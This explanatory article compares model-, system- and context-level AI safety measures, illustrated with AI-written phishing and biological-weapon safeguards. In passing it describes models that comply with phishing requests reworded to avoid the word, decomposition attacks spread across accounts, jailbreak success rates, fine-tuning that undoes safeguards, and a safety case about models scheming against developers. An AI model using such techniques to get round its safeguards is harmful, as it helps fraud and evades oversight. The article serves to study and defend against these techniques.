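# Choosing where to intervene for AI safety: the model, the system or the deployment context

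## Models, systems and deployment contexts, and the dispute over where safety lies

AI safety is the study and practice of preventing harm from artificial intelligence. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) reports no consensus on what makes a research topic part of the field, and the label covers work as different as studying how neural networks work internally and drafting proposals for governments. A safety measure can change the AI model itself, the software and access rules around the model, or the setting in which people use its output.

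People disagree about whether the model, the system or the deployment context deserves the most effort. In March 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that most safety questions cannot be answered by looking at the model alone. Cullen O'Keefe, who writes on AI and law, replied in May that safety sometimes is a model property. Both pieces are newsletter posts, but companies and legislatures face the same question whenever they decide where to put a safeguard.

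### Three levels in one product

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses ChatGPT to explain the difference between a model and a system. GPT-5 is a model that processes text, images and audio, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

A model is a trained network as it exists before anyone builds a product around it. It is defined by its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between the network's units. Training adjusts these numbers to improve the outputs. The system is the model together with the prompts, filters, tools, permissions, accounts and monitoring that a company uses to run it. The deployment context is the setting where someone uses the outputs, including its people, institutions, laws and other defences.

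Suppose a pupil asks ChatGPT for 800 words on the causes of the First World War and hands them in as her own. The model produced the words. The system gave her an account, a chat window and perhaps a web search. The deployment context is her school, including the teacher who knows how she normally writes and the exam she will sit without a computer. Each level allows a different intervention. OpenAI could train the model to refuse essay requests, but it would then also refuse a teacher who wants a specimen answer. OpenAI could instead run a tutoring mode for school accounts. The school could move graded writing into the classroom.

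Distinguishing the model from the system is useful in practice because the two can change separately. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that a company building its product on another firm's model may not control when that model changes. The company therefore cannot count on the configuration it tested staying the same.

In practice, these terms are used less precisely than the definitions suggest. In *AI Safety* (2026), the "AI system" under examination can be a bare model or an agent that already has its own software and guardrails. If someone adds another layer of oversight to that agent, the whole can become the system at the next level up. The term "model" can also be ambiguous. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use) claiming that its AI was unable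 to scheme, meaning to pursue its own goals without its developers' knowledge. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its long-term memory, tools, guardrails and scaffolding (the added software that lets a model plan and act). This is a serious gap because a model that cannot do something alone may be able to do it with tools and a memory.

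The same looseness appears in legislation. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the legal research institute LawAI observes that the Act defines a "serious incident" only in terms of systems, yet its rules for models rely on that definition.

### Sorting measures by what they change

A model-level intervention changes the weights, for instance by filtering the training data or training the model to refuse certain requests. A system-level intervention changes what surrounds the weights, such as classifiers that scan inputs and outputs, identity checks, tool permissions and account bans. A context-level intervention acts where people use the outputs, for example through email filtering, DNA order screening or professional supervision.

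A measure's level does not depend on who requires it. A statute can require a developer to filter training data (the model level), a chatbot company to check users' ages (the system level), or a DNA manufacturer to screen its customers (the deployment context). Measures that companies adopt voluntarily can also fall at any of these levels.

Companies' own documents tend to group safety measures differently. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the safety policies of twelve companies. It puts access rules and model-level measures under one heading, "model deployment mitigations", and gives protection of the weights from theft its own heading. Kenton, Orr and colleagues (2025), describing Google DeepMind's approach to misuse, list security, access restrictions, monitoring and model safety mitigations, of which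 only the last alters the weights.

A single incident can call for changes at more than one level. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how a model that staff used internally for long-running tasks failed in ways that the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and then, at the model level, improved the model's alignment over long tasks. At the system level, it added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more visibility and control. It also built new evaluations, which don't belong to any level because a test measures risk but doesn't reduce it unless someone acts on the result.

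Some measures are harder to assign to one level. A trained refusal and a separate filter can look identical to the user, since ChatGPT declines in both cases. But a trained refusal is part of the model's weights and is copied with them, while a filter protects only the product that includes it. The filter may itself be a neural network, and *AI Safety* accordingly counts independent supervisory models among the model-level components. If measures are instead classified by what they change, the filter belongs to the system, because adding it leaves the original model unchanged.

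A system prompt is text that the operator places ahead of the user's conversation, such as an instruction to discuss only cooking. It is a system-level intervention because it can change behaviour a great deal without changing the model's weights, but it works only as well as the model has been trained to follow such instructions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* argues from cases like this that prompts, retrieved documents, tool interfaces and user workflows shape a model's behaviour so much that nobody can assess its safety apart from the surrounding system and its use.

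Identity checks can be system-level or context-level measures, depending on who runs them. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, considers requests that are harmless or harmful depending on who makes them and why. A safety system that infers the purpose from the wording of a request is easy to fool, because the user chooses the wording. Wybitul proposes relying on evidence that is harder to fake, such as institutional affiliation or know-your-customer checks like those used in banking. The system would let the model give sensitive answers to users with the right verification and block them for everyone else. When the AI provider runs the check, it is a system-level measure, even though it uses a fact about the deployment context. The same check is a context-level measure if a laboratory supplier runs it on its own customers.

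An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Publishing the weights is a decision about access rather than a model-level measure, because it does not change the weights themselves. It gives whoever downloads them control of the whole system level. According to Bengio and colleagues, the developer then cannot recall the model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where no one monitors them.

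The developer can still influence the model only through what training put into the weights, and that is not secure either. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) discusses "unlearning" techniques, which aim to make a model resistant to harmful modification. It reports that researchers had recently reversed them by fine-tuning (further training) on fewer than 100 examples. Some evidence suggested that filtering harmful topics out of the original training data holds up better.

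### Terms for describing a threat

A threat model is a description of who or what could cause a harm, by what means and in what steps. For the pupil's essay, it includes a pupil, a deadline and an unsupervised evening. The school needs this description to tell that a classroom exam would help and a filter for violent language would not.

Deployment knowledge means facts about who uses a system, for what purpose, with which tools and what other defences are in place. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case were also troubled by the lack of this information. The safety case applied to "internal deployment", and the reviewers had to infer that employees might use the model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes that the safety case did not comprehensively describe which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight.

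A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Prompt injection is a closely related attack. According to developers' own figures, its success rate fell slightly across major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, but Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what existing models and other technology already make possible. Narayanan and Kapoor want this to be the standard for deciding whether to release a model, and they want it to account for defences that already exist outside the model. In earlier work with a larger group of researchers, they applied the standard and found that open models added little risk in cybersecurity, specifically the automated search for vulnerabilities, but substantial risk in the creation of non-consensual intimate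 images. Those findings apply to the models of early 2024. Such estimates go out of date when either the model or the baseline changes, and in AI both change quickly.

Every safeguard fails in some cases, so developers often combine several, a strategy known as defence in depth. This helps most when each safeguard reduces some risk that the others leave. For example, a second filter adds little if it misses the same requests as the first.

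### What the two sides claimed in 2024

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety depends to a large extent on the context in which a model is deployed, a more qualified claim than the title suggests. They think that, with a few exceptions, safety questions are meaningful only for a specified context. Their main reason is that a model often lacks the information needed to distinguish harmful uses from innocent ones. Their argument concerns misuse in which the model does exactly what its developers intended, rather than jailbreaks, which they regard as potentially fixable.

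They restrict the claim mostly to misuse, which for them includes students cheating on homework as well as malicious acts. They think the argument also applies, "though less strongly", to bias, accidents and several other failures, but they don't analyze these fully. They exclude people's overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice, and say that studying models makes sense in that case.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions even within misuse. One is content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated sexual images of children; another is the reproduction of memorised copyrighted text. They originally included intimate images of adults who did not consent, but removed them after a reader objected that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. They still thought it worthwhile for developers to make the model itself refuse to generate any nude images, at least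 when its weights are closed.

They therefore recommend that defences against misuse sit mainly outside models. They say red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, should give early warning of what adversaries can now do instead of certifying a model as safe. Third parties should lead it, they argue, because a developer has little reason to look hard for dangers it cannot fix. They add that their point "is not that red teaming or aligning models is useless".

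Narayanan and Kapoor's category "outside models" includes both context-level and system-level measures. Email scanners are context-level. Monitoring queries and suspending accounts are system-level, and only a company that keeps control of the system can do them, which they see as a safety advantage of closed models. An investigator who reviews an account with hundreds of queries has much more to go on than a model judging one query at a time. Because Narayanan and Kapoor contrast the model with everything else, they leave open how to choose between system and context.

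O'Keefe thought the essay made some important points and some incorrect ones. In his post, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, he uses the phrase in a practical sense, to mean that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model. He argues that other measures belong at the level of the system or the deployment context, that finding the best place takes skill and careful thought, and that blanket statements excluding one level are unhelpful.

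The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor mostly discuss where one can *judge* safety, and O'Keefe mostly discusses where one can *improve* it. Similarly, the danger of a medicine depends on the dose and the patient, but its manufacturer may still be able to make it less toxic. The two sides still disagree about where to start. Narayanan and Kapoor would look outside the model first and treat model-level fixes as exceptions, while O'Keefe would start without a presumption either way. How much this disagreement matters depends on how common the exceptions are, which no general argument can settle.

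*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for licensing high-risk uses, has a section headed "Why Model-Level Safety Will Always Fail", which is the kind of blanket statement O'Keefe objected to. It supports the claim with examples of harms that it traces to unregulated deployment, including discriminatory healthcare algorithms and biased hiring systems. Even if it traces them correctly, these examples show that some harms need a remedy outside the model, but not that changing a model never lowers any risk.

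*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which deals with AI that escapes human control, also steers policymakers away from the model, but for a more modest reason. It recommends acting on deployment context, affordances (roughly, what a system has the means to do) and permissions because too much about models' capabilities and propensities is still uncertain. That reason would weaken if the science improved. The playbook calls its approach complementary.

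### Other ways to divide the field

The International AI Safety Report groups safeguards by when they are used. In the November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues distinguish methods that developers apply during training, methods they apply when building a model into a product, and tools for monitoring after deployment, such as watermarks that help trace AI-generated content. They add a last layer, societal resilience, which is society's ability to resist, recover from or adapt to harms. The 2026 edition groups the technical safeguards similarly, into safer models, monitoring and control during deployment, and monitoring of the wider ecosystem.

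The scheme suits a developer planning a release. Its early stages match the model and system levels fairly well, and societal resilience belongs to the deployment context. Monitoring after release is harder to assign to one level, because it includes both a company watching its own accounts and a newspaper checking a photograph for a watermark.

Safety engineers divide safety work by how much the analyst knows about how a system will be used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "downstream safety" for the work of engineers who assess a product in its operating context. They start from hazards, which are situations that could give rise to harm, and work back to the faults that might cause them. In upstream safety, developers of general-purpose models test for dangerous capabilities, such as help with bioweapons, largely without reference to a particular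 application.

The paper's example of why context matters is a humanoid robot whose safety analyses for a care home and a factory have very little in common. In a care home, the robot may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit its force and demand high integrity from its control software. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

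Engineers have tried to assess parts without knowing how they will be used. The car industry's standard ISO 26262 permits this for a "safety element out of context", and McDermid and colleagues compare it to the testing of general-purpose models. In their experience, covering every possible arrangement of an electric motor, which might drive each wheel separately or sit alone on the rear axle, was harder than analysing one actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor. They also note that engineers may aim for one unsafe failure in a million operations or fewer, while jailbreak attempts in tests of AI models succeed tens of percent of the time. Whether that is alarming, they say, depends on the context of use, which the upstream frameworks mostly leave out.

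Upstream and downstream do not correspond to model and context. An input filter is part of the system, but McDermid and colleagues count it as upstream because it is among the general safeguards that model developers supply. They also don't want engineers to choose between upstream and downstream. They sketch a modular safety case in which evidence about a general-purpose model supports an argument about a model for one purpose, which in turn supports an argument about the whole system in use.

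A more demanding tradition, system safety, treats safety as a property that emerges from technology, people and institutions together. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson to AI and concludes that technical choices about the model cannot by themselves make an AI system safe. His "system" includes users and institutions, so it covers both the system and the deployment context as defined above. Predictive policing is one of his examples. Even if developers correct the bias in a model's outputs, officers with discretion may still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police, and those arrest records then become training data.

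Dobbe leaves room for safety work on the model, though his view is easy to mistake for the blanket dismissal. In a heading in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), his later reply to the first International AI Safety Report, he writes that safety is "never solely" designed into models. His account of a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing the highway, includes work on the model as a possible remedy. Investigators found that the car's automated control system could not identify the truck and that the design let the driver disengage for long periods. Dobbe asks for better protection against such disengagement. He also asks that the vision system either be made able to detect predictable events like a crossing truck or be used only where its errors cannot create a hazard.

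## Phishing emails: harm that the model cannot see

Phishing is fraud by message. The attacker poses as someone the recipient trusts and hopes they will click a link, open a file or hand over a password. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one person. Phishing is the first example in *AI safety is not a model property*, and it is probably the one that suits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument best. The argument has four steps:

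1. Whether an email does harm depends on facts outside its text, such as what is on the linked page.
2. An attacker who asks a model to write the email can withhold those facts.
3. A model that cannot tell malicious requests from innocent ones must refuse both or neither, and refusing both would mean refusing to write emails.
4. Defences must therefore lie mainly outside the model.

The claim about outside facts holds up well. The claims that attackers can hide those facts, and that the only choice is then to refuse everything or nothing, need more qualification.

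### How well AI-written phishing works

The argument matters because models write good phishing emails. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test at a large educational organisation that used emails such as a message from a supervisor to a direct report. Staff opened the emails, clicked the links and entered data at similar rates whether AI or a person had written them.

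Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a tool that searched the web for each target, wrote a profile of the person, then composed and sent an email based on it. They randomly divided 101 volunteers into four groups. Of those who received an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails and 56% for automated emails that a person had checked.

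With about 25 people in each group, the differences among the top three rates are not meaningful, but all three are far higher than the rate for the ordinary email. The volunteers came mostly from universities and expected targeted marketing emails. They had also told the researchers their affiliation and field, which made the tool's search easier, so a real attacker might do worse with strangers. The human experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the tool wrote a separate one for each person. The researchers took about 34 minutes per target to do the tool's work by hand, and the tool did it for about four cents.

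*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports a much lower click rate from a later experiment. The researchers sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 people (11%) clicked. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that AI-written phishing can fool older people, but not whether it fools more of them than human-written phishing does.

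The marginal risk therefore seems to come less from how persuasive the emails are than from how little they cost. Attackers once tailored emails to only a few people, but models let them do this for thousands. Developers have since replaced the models in these trials with more capable ones, so the results are better read as a lower bound than as a current estimate.

### The text and the page behind the link

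One of the automated emails in the 2024 experiment praised the recipient's recent paper and invited them to join a research project, with a link and an application deadline. If the link led to a real project, the same email would be legitimate. Heiding and colleagues conclude that a good phishing email differs from an ordinary one only in the sender's intentions. Most models refused when the researchers asked for a phishing email, but complied when the request didn't call it phishing.

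In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed ten test phishing emails that UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system, sent to its staff in 2023. A notice about vacation policy fooled 30.8% of recipients, and one about the dress code fooled 27.7%. A warning that the recipient's Outlook account needed a reset fooled only 1.8%. The two most effective emails looked like routine office mail, which a model can't reasonably refuse to write.

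Scammers also need things other than emails, and some of these are suspicious even without context. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation, "False Witness", that posed as law firms and offered to recover money for victims of earlier frauds. The scammers used OpenAI's models to make a fake New York State Bar Association membership card. Forged professional credentials have few innocent uses, so training a model to refuse to make them would inconvenience few honest users.

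### What attackers hide and what they give away

An attacker can easily hide the purpose of a single request, but hiding it across months of requests from the same account is harder.

Another operation in the same report, "Silver Lining Playbook", shows what this adds. A small set of ChatGPT accounts drafted emails in English to American state officials and policy analysts, supposedly from employees of a Hong Kong consulting firm. Such an email may contain nothing objectionable. But the users wrote their prompts in the simplified characters typical of mainland China, not the traditional ones typical of Hong Kong. They worked mostly during mainland business hours and connected through VPNs, which conceal a user's location. They also asked about the locations of federal buildings and how to use face-swapping software. Plenty of honest people use a VPN or write simplified Chinese, but OpenAI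 banned these accounts because of the combination of signs.

Some attackers make little effort to hide what they are doing. In "Date Bait", a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men, the scammers had ChatGPT produce daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to extract at the end. A few users in the network asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an adversary can withhold the context, but doing so consistently takes discipline, which many criminals evidently lack.

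Evidence can also come from outside the provider. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts that drafted short, formally polite emails from academic and conference personas. The same accounts asked for help with malware. In at least one case, the address used to register an account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Narayanan and Kapoor had already noted that analysts can use an attack that has happened as evidence of intent.

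When one AI agent researches the target, writes the email, sends it and counts the clicks, the provider's servers handle most of the attack. The same would be true of an agent that runs a whole computer intrusion. But the provider has to connect the steps to recognize the attack. In the 2024 experiment, the models never refused the reconnaissance work, and Heiding and colleagues suspect that safeguards work less well when a model acts as an agent.

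Attackers can exploit this by dividing the work. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* discusses "decomposition attacks", which split a plainly harmful request into a series of mundane questions. A company can reconstruct the request from an account's history, unless the attacker has spread the questions over several accounts or companies. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the groups it catches increasingly appear to use more than one model. The phishers with the academic personas were also looking into automation through DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, where OpenAI could not see their activity.

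### Counting false alarms

Even a good filter can flag more harmless requests than malicious ones, because malicious requests are rare. Suppose a provider receives one million requests to draft an email, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

The filter then catches 90 malicious requests. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 harmless requests. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags, about 0.9%, are correct. If the provider blocks everything the filter flags, it blocks about 111 harmless requests for each malicious one. If staff instead spend two minutes reviewing each flag, they need about 336 hours.

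Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help a great deal, because the same filter would then flag about 100 harmless requests and nearly half of its flags would be right. Such a rate is more realistic where dangerous requests look different from ordinary ones, as many requests about biological weapons do. Phishing requests often look identical to ordinary ones, and no filter can separate identical texts, so the assumed 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate are generous.

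Some harmless requests contain real scams, because people paste in suspicious messages to ask whether they are genuine. By OpenAI's own count, reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. A filter that reacted to scam text would also catch some people who are trying to avoid scams.

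Now suppose the same million requests come from 20,000 accounts with 50 requests each, and that two of these accounts sent all the malicious ones. The filter will flag about 45 requests from each attacker and an average of 0.5 from each harmless account. If staff review only accounts with ten or more flags, they will find both attackers and, as long as the filter's errors are independent, almost nobody else.

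The filter's errors would not be independent in practice, because a marketing agency that writes urgent emails about expiring offers might set it off every time. Counting flags therefore works less well than the example suggests, and investigators need other evidence, such as the working hours and the daily "kill" reports. An attacker could also open 100 accounts and send one malicious request from each, so the provider would again have to judge each request on its own.

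Judging accounts is slower too. The scammers' messages suggest that Date Bait was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day before the ban, though OpenAI could not verify this. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that developers published too little to show how well such monitoring works. OpenAI's case reports have since shown that it catches some operations, but they can't show what share, because nobody can count the accounts that investigators missed.

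### Raising the attacker's costs

Besides refusing both malicious and innocent requests or refusing neither, a provider can make attacks slower or more expensive. It can limit how many emails a new account drafts, ask for proof of identity or suspend an account. None of these measures requires the provider to distinguish every malicious request from every innocent one.

How much they help depends on the attacker's profit margin, which Heiding and colleagues estimated. They assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, a figure taken from ordinary marketing, and that each payment brings $136. At the 54% click rate of their automated emails, each email earns about $1.72 on average. It costs five cents to produce and takes one minute of work. If the attacker's time is valued at $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage, the profit is about $95 an hour. The same attacker would lose about $2 an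 hour writing emails by hand at the level of the human experts. These estimates are probably too high, because they leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money.

On these figures, one extra minute of work per email cuts the profit roughly in half, to about $45 an hour, and the profit disappears only when each email takes about 18 minutes. If only 0.6% of clicks led to a payment, the lowest rate the researchers considered, it would disappear at about four minutes. Making each email take longer would therefore discourage attackers with poor returns long before it stopped the successful ones.

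Trained refusals slow an attacker less than this suggests, because the attacker has to find wording that works only one time and can then reuse it for thousands of targets. Suspending an account has a more lasting effect if the attacker cannot open another. In August 2026, OpenAI banned the accounts of a scam network in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

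A determined, well-funded group can absorb such costs. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider effort seems to have had hundreds of staff and run AI models on its own machines, where no provider can suspend an account.

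### Defences where the email arrives

A mail filter can check information that the writing model doesn't have, including the sender's address and the link's destination. It also works regardless of which model or person wrote the email. UC San Diego Health accidentally tested its own filter when the rules meant to let its test phishing emails through were wrong for one group of staff in each of two months. Microsoft's filter quarantined nearly all of the test emails sent to those groups. However, the emails came from a training company's template library, so they may be easier for a filter to recognise than a message written for one person.

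Many filters look for text that people have already reported. Heiding and colleagues had to soften their ordinary phishing email repeatedly before every mail program they tried would accept it. A model can write a new email for each target, so these filters have no reported text to match.

Language models can also help detect phishing. In the same project, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms, and it often gave the sender's details as its reason for suspicion. However, the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 15%, which would make a filter unusable in a normal inbox. Heiding and Lermen add that attackers can run the same models and revise an email until it passes. They prefer cryptographic proof of who sent a message and identity checks on people who buy web domains.

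Training staff to spot phishing is also a context-level measure, and the UC San Diego Health exercises were a randomised trial of it. The hospital divided 19,789 employees into five groups and sent everyone one test email a month for eight months. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page, and each group got a different kind of training. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw only an error message.

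On average, the share of people who clicked was only 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups. Ho and colleagues also found no link between how recently employees had taken the hospital's compulsory annual course and how often they clicked. By the eighth month, 56% of all employees had fallen for at least one email.

The main reason seems to be that few people did the training. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later, but people who finish such exercises may be more careful anyway. The trial covered a single organisation and counted clicks rather than stolen passwords. Even so, it shows that a measure outside the model may not work. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion helps to show where to look for a defence, but someone still has to test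 each option, which fits the case-by-case approach of *AI safety is sometimes a model property*.

Ho and colleagues think an organisation with limited money would probably do better to spend it on technical measures such as hardware sign-in keys and password managers. A password manager fills in a password only on the website it belongs to, so if an employee believes the email and clicks, the manager leaves the form on the fake page blank. It relies on the true identity of the linked page, which the attacker hid from the model.

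Sign-in protection does not protect someone who willingly sends money. Date Bait found its victims through social media advertisements and moved them to the messaging app Telegram, so mail filters and password managers could not block it. The last chance to stop a fraud like this may be when the victim pays. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's experiment told them that he had recently almost lost money to a real phishing scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

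## Biological weapons: measures at all three levels

A biological weapon takes specialised knowledge, laboratory skill and physical material, so blocking access to any one of them may stop an attempt. Developers, DNA suppliers and governments have built safeguards in the model, the system and the deployment context. Changing the model also looks more promising here than it does against fraud, because a phishing email is ordinary language that any model able to write office mail can produce.

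### From information to release

AI developers design these safeguards mainly against individuals or small groups who want to cause an outbreak but have little training in biology. Governments with weapons programmes pose a different threat because they already employ experts. Even a small attack can do great damage. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, the anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. About 32,000 people took preventive antibiotics, and decontaminating postal buildings cost more than $200 million.

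A would-be attacker has to choose an agent, learn how to make it, obtain the materials, do the laboratory work, produce enough of the agent and release it. Failure at any step ends or at least delays the attempt.

AI could most obviously help someone develop a biological weapon by providing information, though much of that information was public before language models existed. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the first private efforts against misuse of synthetic DNA to the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002. A novice probably needs less help finding the published science than carrying it out and working out why an experiment failed. Models might provide some of that help. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that AI systems outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory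 procedures.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describe in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) what a model would have to provide before a novice gained much from it. In their view, its answers must be detailed, specific and reliable, because a novice cannot check them, and it must help with the great majority of the questions that come up. If they are right, a safeguard can let an occasional answer through and still prevent most of the harm, as long as nobody finds a way around it that works for question after question.

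AI tools other than language models also matter. Hindustan Times describes a study from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, published in August 2026, in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria and may help to develop treatments. In another project, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of producing a standard protein from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running. For now, such tools probably help experts more than novices, but automation could eventually replace some of the manual skill that novices lack.

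### A trial with novices in a real laboratory

High scores on written questions don't show that a model helps anyone at a laboratory bench. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial to test whether models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. All of them could use the internet, and 77 also had access to the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

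For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks were to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a type of virus used in gene therapy and measure RNA. The staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

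The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without models (6.6%), a difference too small to mean much. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

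Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis they had not planned before the trial, which pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that access to models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The same method gave 1.32 for the core sequence as a whole. The first interval includes the possibility of no effect, but it makes a very large average effect in this setting unlikely.

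Other results point towards a modest benefit. Of the participants with models, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Yet people who used the models more did not do better, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows cell handling better than text does.

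Models did worst at helping with DNA assembly, where they frequently gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. According to Homeland Security Newswire, a later analysis of the participants' conversations by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND found that the models often gave incorrect advice. This suggests that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. The reassuring result may not last, because better models may well stop making these errors, even though they will not give beginners hands-on skill.

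The trial therefore can't show how much the models of 2026 help. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology tools that make fewer errors when analysing sequences, and they expect people to get better at drawing useful answers from models. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial was also too small for the success rates it found. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. At the actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

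The work was easier than a real project would be, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or connect the tasks into one process. The success rate of about 6% therefore does not estimate how many novices could make a virus on their own.

### Removing the knowledge from the training data

Developers usually add safeguards after a model's main training by teaching it to refuse harmful requests, but the dangerous knowledge stays in the weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that people can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind within a few hundred training steps, each of which adjusts the weights on a small batch of text. The researchers instead tried to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start.

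Their method has two stages, because reading hundreds of millions of documents closely would cost too much. In the first stage, software searches each document for keywords. The researchers had a language model compile the keyword list from 24,453 scientific documents on subjects related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of these keywords, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training data.

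Keywords alone cannot distinguish a dangerous document from a school textbook that mentions pathogens. In the second stage, a small language model reads each document caught by the keyword list, estimates how likely it is to contain unwanted knowledge, and excludes it if the estimate is above a set threshold. The researchers trained this classifier on examples labelled by experts and by another model. Because the classifier reads only a small part of the data, it used an estimated 0.83% as much computing as training the main language model.

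The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights). For the model with the strictest filter, they skipped the second stage and removed every document with enough keywords, about 8% of its main training data. For a second model, they used the classifier only in the final phase of training, where it reduced the share of documents removed from about 9% to 5%. Its main benefit was to keep harmless biology documents that the keyword list would have removed.

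O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about subjects close to biological weapons. The questions are fairly harmless themselves and serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of them right, so the researchers removed questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. They also used a version in which the model could not compare the options, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce the models' general knowledge.

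In the most important test, the researchers attacked the weights by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of threat-related scientific text, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards. They also still lacked the threat-related knowledge after further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text, which quickly disabled a rival safeguard called circuit breaking. This matters because companies routinely adapt open-weight models to their own needs, and few of them would notice that they had broken a safeguard.

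O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about how much protection filtering gives. Their attack took about 17 hours on two specialised processors, and they point out that anyone able to run 100 training steps can probably run thousands. They think good training data may be harder to get than computing power. The dataset project they drew on cost more than $200,000, and they suspect that dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble. Nobody has established how large that obstacle is. The models were also small and far from competitive with the best of their size, so the experiment doesn't show whether filtering works as well for much more capable models.

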